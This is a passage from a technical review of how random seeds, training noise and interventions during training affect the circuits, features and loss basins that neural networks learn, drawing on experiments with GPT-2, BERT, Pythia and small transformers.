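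Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads are unimportant by switching off heads one at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones. The correlations within individual layers were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that runs differ only in unimportant parts.

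The residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, was more similar across runs than the heads were, so different heads might add up to much the same result. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and a higher score on one scale doesn't prove greater agreement than a lower score on the other.

Individual neurons are much less consistent across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using their activity on 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared every pair of neurons, so differences in neuron order can't explain the low figure. But one model may use a single neuron for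 a job that another spreads over several, and a search for matching pairs would miss that.

### Swapping activity between prompts

Attention patterns and correlations don't establish how a component affects the output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used interchange interventions on five GPT-2 small models trained identically except for the seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Eva and Paul met, Paul gave a book to", where the next word should be "Eva". Changing the second "Paul" to "Eva" makes "Paul" the right answer.

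They replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last token with the outputs from the other version of the sentence. An intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other name. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences, as well as every pair of heads in the whole model.

| Seed | Accuracy on the task | Success with the best single head | Success with the best pair | Layers of the best pair |
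|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8 and 10 |
| 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8 and 10 |
| 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8 and 10 |
| 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8 and 10 |
| 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8 and 9 |

The results were very similar across the models. In each one, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. That pair always combined a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, counting the first layer as 0.

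With a success-rate threshold of 95 per cent, two of the five models need three heads instead of two. The threshold is partly responsible for what He and colleagues present as a difference in circuit size. The models' best pairs of heads had success rates from 90.5 to 97.5 per cent, and the threshold splits that continuous range into two groups. During the second half of training, the number of heads needed by the model with seed 21 went from two to three and back, while its best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent.

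OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads even at the lower threshold, and its best pair of heads succeeded only 46.6 per cent of the time. Models with nearly equal accuracy therefore used different mechanisms, but the seed may not be the cause, because OpenAI's model also had different training data and scales its attention differently.

Because the interventions changed only the last token, they identify only the heads that deliver the information at the end. Earlier steps, such as detecting which name occurs twice, could still differ between seeds.

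Simpler networks varied more. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At the 90 per cent threshold, the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one. Each network had only six hidden units, so these differences are relatively large.

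Sharma and colleagues also found an exception when they trained four small transformers, each from a different seed, to make verbs agree with their subjects. All four reached over 99 per cent accuracy. Blocking the verb's attention to its subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy but not the fourth, which suggests that the fourth had another way to produce the answer.

### Variation that comes from the analysis

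Some apparent differences between runs come from the methods researchers use to find circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting circuits repeatedly from the same models. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a task in which the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, as induction heads do.

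Their method removes a connection if doing so has little effect on the output. For each model, they ran it three times on sequences of tokens from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

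Further tests gave no reliable support for this. Connections found with only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction of a circuit under the same conditions also produced different connections that did the same job.

The extraction method would also give a negative result on copying if it couldn't detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers they trained to follow two different rules. In six of them, switching off components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network, and the method detected the difference. This makes the negative result more convincing, though the test doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

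They also found a problem with a common test of circuits, which keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the method had removed. Keeping only the selected connections lowered a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The test can therefore make two circuits look equally good by restoring the connections in which they differ.

The choice of test sentences adds more noise. He et al. examined the usual practice of trying many candidate sets of heads on the same sentences and reporting a circuit if any set passes the threshold. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. When the best candidate was in fact half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly reported a circuit 38 per cent of the time with 100 sentence pairs and 16 per cent with 2,000.

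Sparse autoencoders can also introduce variation, even when the model being studied stays the same. These are small networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, and their own starting weights are random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When they used about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

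Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such results don't rule out a stable set of underlying features. In their theory, a small autoencoder recovers the most common features in its data, and a larger one adds rarer features. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to one with 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. These experiments varied size and data, so they don't directly contradict the finding about seeds. Common features could be stable while most of the rare ones in a large autoencoder depend on the seed.

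Anyone comparing two training runs therefore needs to repeat the analysis on each of them. If two circuits extracted from the same model share 60 per cent of their connections, and so do two circuits from different runs after matching the heads, the comparison gives no evidence that the seed changed anything. If circuits from the same model share 90 per cent but circuits from different runs still share only 60 per cent, variation between repeats of the analysis doesn't fully explain the difference between runs.

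### The level at which runs agree

The evidence supports weak universality better than strong universality. Across runs, components do fairly similar jobs in roughly the same parts of the network. The number of components that share a job varies more, and individual neurons vary more still. Bali and colleagues grouped heads from all their models by activity, and heads at the same relative depth tended to land in the same group, even when the models had different numbers of layers. This is probably because some steps have to come before others, as the previous-token head has to come before the induction head.

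The conference abstract *Same features, different encodings* reports a similar result for networks with different training histories. It compares steady learning with grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it performs well on new ones. On modular addition, handwritten digits and a task from physics, both kinds of network learned the same features, but one could encode them up to ten times as efficiently as the other.

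Runs can count as having learned the same mechanism if the mechanism is described vaguely enough. Every accurate network for modular addition "adds numbers", whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a memorised table. Agreement is informative only if the shared description predicts the effects of interventions. The five GPT-2 models share a description that meets this standard. Someone who had studied the first four could have predicted that intervening on a single pair of heads in the later layers of the fifth would be enough to switch its answer, though they would still have had to search the fifth model to find the pair.

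## Which source of randomness decides, and when

If two runs place the same circuit in different heads, or keep different frequencies in modular addition, something random in training must have separated them, which could be the starting weights, the order of the data or noise that enters later. Jordan lists four earlier studies that disagree about which matters most. Fort and colleagues found that data order changed a network's predictions less than the starting weights did, at least when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the data order made no difference, while fixing the starting weights made runs more alike. Bouthillier and colleagues reported that data order had the larger effect. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much variation as a new seed.

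### Fixing some seeds and varying another

The standard way to separate the sources is a factorial design. Jordan wrote a training program with one seed for the starting weights, one for the data order and one for augmentation. With all three seeds fixed, every run produces the same network. The experiment then has three steps:

1. Vary all three seeds over many runs and measure the spread in test accuracy.
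2. Fix two seeds, vary only the third, and measure the spread again.
3. Repeat this for each of the other two seeds.

If each source added its own share of the variation, varying one alone should give a smaller spread than varying all three. This happened in short training. After one epoch, the standard deviation was 1.33 percentage points when all three seeds varied, and varying any one alone gave 25 to 40 per cent less variance. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.45 points when all three varied and 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied.

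With 32 or more epochs of training, the difference between varying one source of randomness and varying all three almost disappeared. Over 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied, and 0.160 when the starting weights, data order and augmentation all varied. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation also gave a standard deviation of about 0.160 points.

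In Jordan's short training runs, changing one starting weight by 0.1 per cent had less effect than a new seed. Networks with and without this change disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5 per cent. After 128 epochs, the small change caused almost as much disagreement as a new seed. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. The later in training Jordan changed the weight, the less the networks disagreed.

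### Why the question can lack an answer

Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the first person wins if the coins match. If we fix either coin and toss only the other, the result is still completely uncertain, and tossing both adds no uncertainty. It makes no sense to ask which coin matters more, because the result depends only on whether they match.

The same reasoning applies to training runs. With two sources, we can write a run's accuracy as

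Y = average + A + B + C

where A depends only on the starting weights, B only on the data order, and C on the particular combination. If V_A, V_B and V_C are the variances of these terms, varying both sources gives a total variance of V_A + V_B + V_C. Varying only the starting weights gives V_A + V_C, averaged over the possible data orders. If this equals the total, V_B must be zero. If varying only the data order also gives the total, V_A must be zero too, and all the variation comes from the combination. No set of starting weights is then lucky in general, since its luck depends on the order of the data.

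Jordan's results for long training are close to this extreme, although 4,000 runs can't rule out a separate contribution of several per cent. The dependence on training length may also explain some of the disagreement between the earlier studies, since each study's findings could be correct for its own training procedure.

But this result is about accuracy on ordinary test images, where most of the differences between runs look like noise on difficult cases. For other outcomes, a single source of randomness can dominate. In the sparse parity experiments, the starting weights largely determined how long a run took to succeed, while different batches changed the time only a little.

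Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose theory Jordan discusses, found another such case in logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. It arises when test data contain features that never occur in training. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The gradient for w₂ is then always zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value whatever the order of the data. On a test example with x₂ = 1, the model's output depends partly on that starting value.

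Jordan's image classifiers fit this theory. Their accuracy varied much less on a new set of ordinary photographs (a true standard deviation of 0.071 points) than on sketches. But Jordan varied all the seeds together, so the experiment doesn't prove that the starting weights were responsible.

### Branching a run

A factorial design can identify a source of variation but not when it had its effect. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced a way to find the time in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019):

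1. Train a network until step t and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and augmentation from step t onwards.
3. Draw a straight line between the two sets of final weights and measure the loss at points along it.
4. Repeat with other values of t.

Researchers call the largest rise in loss along the line the barrier:

barrier = max over q of [L(qw₁ + (1 − q)w₂) − qL(w₁) − (1 − q)L(w₂)]

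Here w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of final weights, and q runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is practically zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers usually treat them as lying in the same basin.

According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a network that share the first epochs of training end in the same linearly connected region, even for large image networks, while copies that separate at the very start usually don't. The early period therefore determines the region, and later differences in data order are too weak to move a network out of it.

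Two runs that put the same computation in different places can have a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network's output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. One run uses the first circuit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, and another run uses the second. Both have zero loss. Halfway between them, all four weights are ½, so the output is ½ and the loss is 0.125. If copies separated after a few epochs have no barrier between them, their main circuits are probably in the same places. This counts against the idea that noise late in training usually decides where a circuit forms.

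The example also shows that two networks can compute the same function despite a barrier between them. If we swap the labels of the two circuits in one run, the networks become identical and the barrier vanishes. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models that can't be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar. This can be true only if we first account for such swaps, or count a different placement as a different mechanism.

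### The effect of one small disturbance

In Frankle's experiment, the copies receive different noise at every step after they separate, so the result doesn't show how small a difference would have been enough. Devin Kwok, Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues tested this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two copies of a network at step t, disturbed one copy once, and trained both with exactly the same batches, augmentation and arithmetic.

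Their main experiments used a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, disturbing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their starting scale was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was changing a single weight. Just 0.5 per cent of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10 per cent of the starting scale produced a barrier. The network therefore becomes more stable throughout training, but most quickly at the beginning.

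The direction of the disturbance mattered later in training but not at the start. Kwok and colleagues compared random changes with changes in the direction of an extra training step on another batch. At the start, both led to high barriers. Later, the network was less sensitive to the random changes than to those from an extra step. Experiments that use ordinary training noise may therefore find that training becomes stable at a different time than experiments with other disturbances do.

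The researchers also checked whether the diverging copies had merely swapped neurons, but reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barrier. A better matching method might have lowered it, though the same kind of method does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher. These results suggest that the copies learned somewhat different functions.

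A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), larger batches and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the wider network with a longer warm-up helped further, but disturbances at the start still led to barriers. The term "butterfly effect" comes from chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the barrier or the distance between the weights, so the comparison with chaos is only a loose one.

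Noise can still move a network within its basin. *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) explains that SGD with a constant learning rate generally doesn't settle at one point near a minimum. Suppose each batch moves a weight halfway towards the best value for that batch. After ten steps, the starting value contributes less than a thousandth of the result, while the last batch contributes half. So early events may determine which basin the network ends up in, while the most recent batches determine its exact weights there. Those exact weights can matter too, since linearly connected networks sometimes give different answers on individual examples.

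### Lottery tickets

Frankle and colleagues used branching to study the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the idea that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone. Researchers usually find a winning ticket by training the full network, keeping the connections whose weights end up largest, and resetting those weights to earlier values. The winning ticket then has to be trained, unlike the masked random networks described earlier.

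*The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes how training a winning ticket twice with different data orders gives linearly connected results, while for other subnetworks of the same kind, performance drops severely between the two results. In the paper's tests of tickets transferred to a 32-layer image network, the largest drop in accuracy between two trained copies was 8.72 per cent for a ticket from a 20-layer network and 69.72 per cent for one from a 14-layer network.

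This link suggests that a subnetwork trains well when its starting weights lead reliably to one basin. It doesn't prove that the winning subnetwork was determined from the start, because researchers choose it after training, when they know which weights became large. Researchers still debate whether anyone could identify it from the starting weights alone.

### Basins that generalise differently

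Which basin a network ends up in matters because networks in different basins can behave differently. When Juneja and colleagues sorted fine-tuned BERT models into basins, the basins largely matched the division between models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words. Saved copies of the weights showed that some runs were trapped, not just slow.

Because the models shared their pre-trained weights, they are less likely to have learned the same circuits in different places. But the data order and the final classifier's starting weights varied together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two determined the basin a run reached. A factorial experiment, which would pair each data order with each set of starting weights, could separate their effects.

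The result was also surprising because fine-tuned image models usually stay in one basin. Kwok and colleagues found that BERT was more sensitive to the size of a disturbance than their image networks were. As in ordinary training, disturbances early in fine-tuning led to higher barriers than later disturbances did.

### Fast and slow paths through training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared the paths that runs took, whereas branching compares their ends. For each task, they trained 40 networks from different seeds and computed 14 statistics from every saved copy of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each copy to one of a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another. The resulting map of training is a single line if all runs pass through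 the same states, and has forks if they don't.

In the map for modular addition with 113 numbers, some runs went directly from the starting state to the state in which they solved the task, while others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer. The paths split just after the networks had memorised the training examples. The overall size of the weights then fell by about 1.7 standard deviations in the fastest runs, and by about 0.6 or 2.1 in slower runs.

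Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and more time spent there is associated with slower success. The share of time that runs spent in each state accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variation in how long they took to solve modular addition. This relationship is partly built into the measure, because a run that succeeds late has to spend more of its time in the states that come before success. The figure describes finished runs and doesn't forecast how long a new one will take.

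Hu and colleagues' more important finding is that forks depend on the training procedure. An 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, followed the same path in all 40 runs. They then removed two standard components that make training smoother: batch normalisation, which keeps the scale of signals under control, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Without them, the map forked at the start. On average, the 29 runs that used the fast branch reached the target accuracy after about 3,530 steps, while the 12 that used the slow branch needed about 7,260. At least one run used both branches.

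When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the modular addition network and used smaller batches, it learned about 30 times faster, and runs with different seeds no longer diverged but all followed the same path. So the task alone doesn't determine how sensitive a run is to its seed. It is unclear how much the smaller batches helped, because Hu and colleagues changed several settings together. Larger batches made training more stable in Kwok's experiments, but these measured whether runs reached the same basin, not how quickly they learned.

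Runs that follow a single path on the map may still learn different circuits. Swapping two neurons leaves the average size and spread of the weights unchanged, so the map can't show where a circuit is. The map is better evidence about when runs separate. In the networks with forked maps, runs separated early, and Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure early differences between a few seeds to judge whether a procedure will be unstable.

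### From starting values to a winning circuit

The clearest evidence that starting weights can determine which circuit a network learns comes from an experiment in which researchers set the relevant starting values themselves. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers that learn to copy from their context. They first described training using a few interpretable numbers.

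The network with output ab shows how such a reduction is possible. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so one number describes training. Musat and colleagues proved a similar result for attention weights trained on data in which token identities are interchangeable and the gaps between relevant passages are random. If the weights begin as a combination of certain simple actions, such as "attend to the previous token", the average gradient changes only the strengths of those actions.

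In this simplified model, 28 strengths describe all the learnable weights of a transformer with two layers and one head in each. Only four grew noticeably in training. Three formed an induction head, and the fourth stored memorised pairs of tokens. When Musat and colleagues removed everything except the three induction strengths, accuracy on copying fell only from 77 per cent to 75. Removing any one of the three reduced it to 5 per cent or less. Training only the four strengths also closely reproduced the course of ordinary training, so the researchers describe the induction head as a winning ticket.

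In this small model, the data strongly influence when the network learns to copy. Memorisation develops first and removes the error on every example it can answer. The gradient that builds the induction head then falls to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its former strength, where r is the share of examples that involve rare tokens and v is the share of the others in which a common token has an unusual partner. If r is 0.1 and v is 0.2, the induction head receives only 28 per cent of the gradient it would otherwise have had. Relevant pairs that occur several times in a text have the opposite effect, strengthening the gradient roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

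The starting weights become decisive when several induction circuits can do the same job. Musat and colleagues gave a transformer three layers with one head each. It had to read four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and supply that token's partner. They used only rare tokens, so memorisation couldn't help. An induction head needs a previous-token head in one layer and a matching head in a later one, which allows three circuits:

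| Layers used | Matching strength the circuit needs | Starting values that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | m₁₂ | High m₁₂ and high m₂₃ |
| 1 and 3 | m₁₃ | Higher m₁₂, although the circuit doesn't use it |
| 2 and 3 | m₂₃ | High m₂₃ |

Here m₁₂ is how strongly layer 2 attends to the information that layer 1 has added, and the other two strengths are defined the same way. There are also two strengths for attending to the previous token and two for reading out the answer, which makes seven in total.

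The experiment covered several thousand seeds:

1. For each seed, draw m₁₂ and m₂₃ at random between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero.
2. Train with SGD for up to 12,000 steps. After every step, remove any change that lies outside the seven strengths.
3. Build three reduced networks from the result, each keeping only one of the circuits.
4. Declare the circuit with the lowest loss the winner, and mark it on a map at the starting values of m₁₂ and m₂₃.

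The strengths that start at zero can still grow, because even an attention head that attends equally to every position passes on a weak signal about the right answer.

The map had distinct regions for the three circuits. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 had a sharp boundary with each of the other two, so a small change in a starting value could change which circuit the network learned. The boundary between the two circuits that begin in layer 1 was more gradual. Musat and colleagues attribute the gradual boundary to cooperation, since both circuits need layer 1 to attend to the previous token and their matching heads are in different layers. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for other purposes.

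Unlike in the earlier example of two competing circuits, the circuit with the strongest start doesn't always win here. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a high m₂₃, which belongs to a rival, the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that a high m₂₃ strengthens this rival, which then holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and leaves room for the one in layers 1 and 2. Their plots of 12 individual runs appear to support this, but they didn't test it by changing a strength partway through training. As with Jordan's seeds, the effect of one starting value depends on another, so the size of a circuit's own starting weights is a poor guide to whether it will win.

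This experiment gives strong evidence that starting values can cause one circuit to win, but only under narrow conditions. The transformer had only attention layers and fixed rules for what each head copies, and Musat and colleagues varied only two of the seven strengths. In an ordinary network, every weight starts at a random value. The proof shows that weights which begin within the simple description will stay there. Musat and colleagues also observed weights that began outside it moving towards it in their two-layer networks, but didn't prove that this must happen. The map therefore can't predict where induction heads will form in a full-sized language model, even if all its starting weights are known.

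## What happens when a structure is blocked or supplied during training

The starting values can determine which of several circuits a network learns, but they don't show whether the network needed that circuit. Ablation, which means deleting the circuit from the finished network, tests only whether the network depends on it now.

A trained network can rely on a structure that it didn't need to learn. Suppose deleting a structure raises a network's loss from 0.10 to 0.30. If a second network, trained in a way that prevents the structure from forming, also reaches 0.10, then there was an equally good solution without it. If the second network reaches 0.08, the structure was keeping the first network from reaching a lower loss, even though deleting it raises the loss. Saphra's objection also applies, since the deletion itself may cause some of the increase.

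Ablation can also make a useful structure look useless. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that several neurons may share a property, so deleting one has little effect. Or a structure may have been needed only during training, to learn something else. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* compares this to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings.

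Researchers can avoid these problems by intervening during training. They can block a structure, supply it ready-made, or train many networks and see what varies with the structure.

### Penalising class-selective neurons

Earlier researchers had deleted class-selective neurons from finished image classifiers and reached conflicting conclusions about their importance. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how many of them formed. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

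(m − r)/(m + r)

where m is its average activity for the class it responds to most and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then trained networks on

L − αS

where L is the ordinary loss and S is the average selectivity of the network's neurons, leaving out the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting.

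An 18-layer network had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6 per cent when α was zero. Penalising selectivity with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity was reduced to 0.12, and it got worse once selectivity went below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity, with positive α, lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25 per cent. Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in two other networks, but a 60 per cent reduction had no effect on accuracy in one, and an 80 per cent reduction lowered it by only half a percentage point in the other.

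Under the penalty, a network might still spread the same information over combinations of neurons, so that no single neuron looks selective. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination in each layer. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Some class information therefore remained near the output.

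This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need most of their class selectivity. It is weaker evidence about why the selectivity forms, because accuracy on new images is not the training loss. A structure can form because it lowers the training loss and still make the network generalise worse. Many kinds of penalty also improve accuracy on new images simply by restricting the network, so part of the two-point gain may have little to do with selectivity.

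Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons as a vestige of early training. They cite a follow-up study by Ranadive and colleagues, who found that networks need selectivity only briefly, near the start. This fits the harm Leavitt and Morcos saw at very low selectivity, but they applied their penalty throughout training, so we can't tell from their results when the harm arose.

### Suppressing grammatical attention

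The 25 language models in which attention to grammatical relations showed no significant correlation with grammar scores were versions of BERT. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested the connection by adding a term to the training loss of new BERT models:

λ × (the sum, over all grammatically related pairs of words, of the strongest attention between them)

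A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. They trained three models from different seeds at each setting. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
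|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

The grammar scores have standard errors of 1 to 5 points, so only the drop under permanent suppression is clear. The timing supports the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues made the attention form earlier, grammar also improved earlier, and when they prevented the attention from forming, the sudden improvement did not occur.

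But promoting the attention made the loss much worse without a clear benefit for grammar. Suppressing it also helped early on, with the loss starting to fall sharply at around step 6,000 instead of the usual 20,000. Chen and colleagues think the suppressed models had found another strategy that relied on more distant words, because these models first improved on masked words shown with a long stretch of context.

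A structure can help with one skill and still delay a better solution, because the structure and the solution reduce some of the same error. Suppose a model could work out 60 of 100 masked words from their grammatical neighbours and 50 from distant context, with 30 words in both groups. Once the model uses the neighbours, only 20 words, instead of 50, still provide a gradient for learning to use distant context, so the model learns to use it more slowly, but still learns.

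This would explain the results of brief suppression. Models released after 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones at 100,000 steps, but the difference had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The early gain may also be an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues tried several release times and chose the one with the lowest loss. Longer suppression did more harm. Models released after the alternative strategy had taken hold did not show the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention, and models released while that strategy was just forming performed worst.

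Brief suppression also had a lasting effect on the models' outputs that isn't visible in the final loss. The outputs of briefly suppressed models differed more from those of ordinary models than ordinary models' outputs differed across seeds. Internal representations were about as similar between suppressed and ordinary models as between two ordinary models with different seeds.

The experiment's main weakness is that the penalty applies to all attention between grammatically related words, whatever its purpose. Such words are often close together and informative for other reasons. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, so BERT may need to attend to nearby words in general rather than to grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely associated with grammatical attention.

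### Supplying parts of an induction circuit

Researchers can block a structure during training to see what a network can do without it, or supply the structure to see what else its absence was delaying. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied structures by "clamping", their term for holding the activity of one part of a network at its ideal value from the first training step while training the rest.

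The earlier chain of three multiplied parts took a time of 99 to reach half strength when every part started at 0.01. If one part is at full strength from the start, the chain behaves like the two-part circuit, which took 4.6 and still had a plateau. If two parts are at full strength, it takes 0.7, and the loss falls smoothly from the first step. A plateau that persists after clamping is therefore a sign that the unclamped parts still depend on one another.

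Singh and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers. Each input contained two labelled images followed by a repeat of one of them, and the correct output was that image's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them didn't help. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels, then improved suddenly as induction heads formed. In the clamping experiments, the second layer had only one working head.

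| Supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost unchanged |
| The previous-token head's attention and output | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's attention and output, and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
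| The previous-token head's attention and output, and matching | Smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts delay one another during training: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Copying became the bottleneck when they increased the number of possible labels, although researchers had often assumed it was easy. Increasing the number of different images slowed matching instead.

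Each part improved without a plateau once its partners were in place, as one would expect if the gradient builds it. But the partners were perfect from the start, which never happens in normal training, so the experiment doesn't show that any part was useful before the others existed. One clue from Singh and colleagues is that early in training, the first-layer heads lowered the loss through their direct effect on the output, and this effect later disappeared. The previous-token heads may therefore have first had a different function. But the test removed all the first-layer heads together, so it can't show whether the same heads changed function.

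Supplying a part can also hinder learning. When Singh and colleagues made every first-layer head attend to the previous token, the network learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

The researchers clamped activity because copying trained weights into a new network gave misleading results. A new second layer learned much faster with a trained first layer from its own seed than with one from either of two other seeds. All three first layers contained working previous-token heads, but each layer seems to have stored its results in directions that suited its own seed's starting weights. So parts that do the same job in two runs may not be interchangeable.

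### Extra heads that speed up learning

With all eight second-layer heads working, most became induction heads. Deleting the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and deleting any other had almost no effect. These small drops understate what the heads could do alone. When Singh and colleagues deleted all the second-layer heads except one, the strongest reached about 98 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the other seven together, and several of the weaker heads also did well.

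They also trained the network from the start with just one second-layer head, repeating this for each of the eight. Each head learned the task, but more slowly than all eight together. The extra heads were therefore unnecessary for the final result, but they sped up learning. The loss can favour several copies of a circuit while there is still error to reduce, and training without weight decay puts no pressure on the network to remove them afterwards.

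The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network, as expected if the heads race to reduce the same error. The rest of the order did not match. The second head to form in the full network was one of the slower ones on its own, so the heads probably also affect each other's growth.

### Strengthening a partly correct pattern

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, strengthened whatever part of the correct attention pattern a network already had, whereas clamping supplies a finished part. Their small transformer received 16 numbers and had to add each one to the number before it, so the correct pattern was to attend only to those two numbers.

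During training, the attention at the correct positions was multiplied by a constant c. If these positions have 5 per cent of the attention, c = 10 raises their share to about 34 per cent. The network learned faster with c = 10, and much more slowly with c = 0.5 or 0.2. Strengthening this attention from step 25, 50 or 75 onward also helped. In ordinary training, the share of attention at the correct positions was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

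These results are direct evidence that an attention pattern is useful even when it is only slightly right. It already gives the later layers something to learn from, and making it stronger or weaker changes how quickly they learn. Selection by the loss requires this kind of gradual path. If the pattern had been useless until complete, multiplying a small trace of it should have made little difference.

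To find out which part was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu took parts from a trained network, froze them and retrained the rest. The plateau almost disappeared when they froze the attention and the embeddings it reads from. It remained when they froze only the embeddings and output layer, or only the layers that process each position separately.

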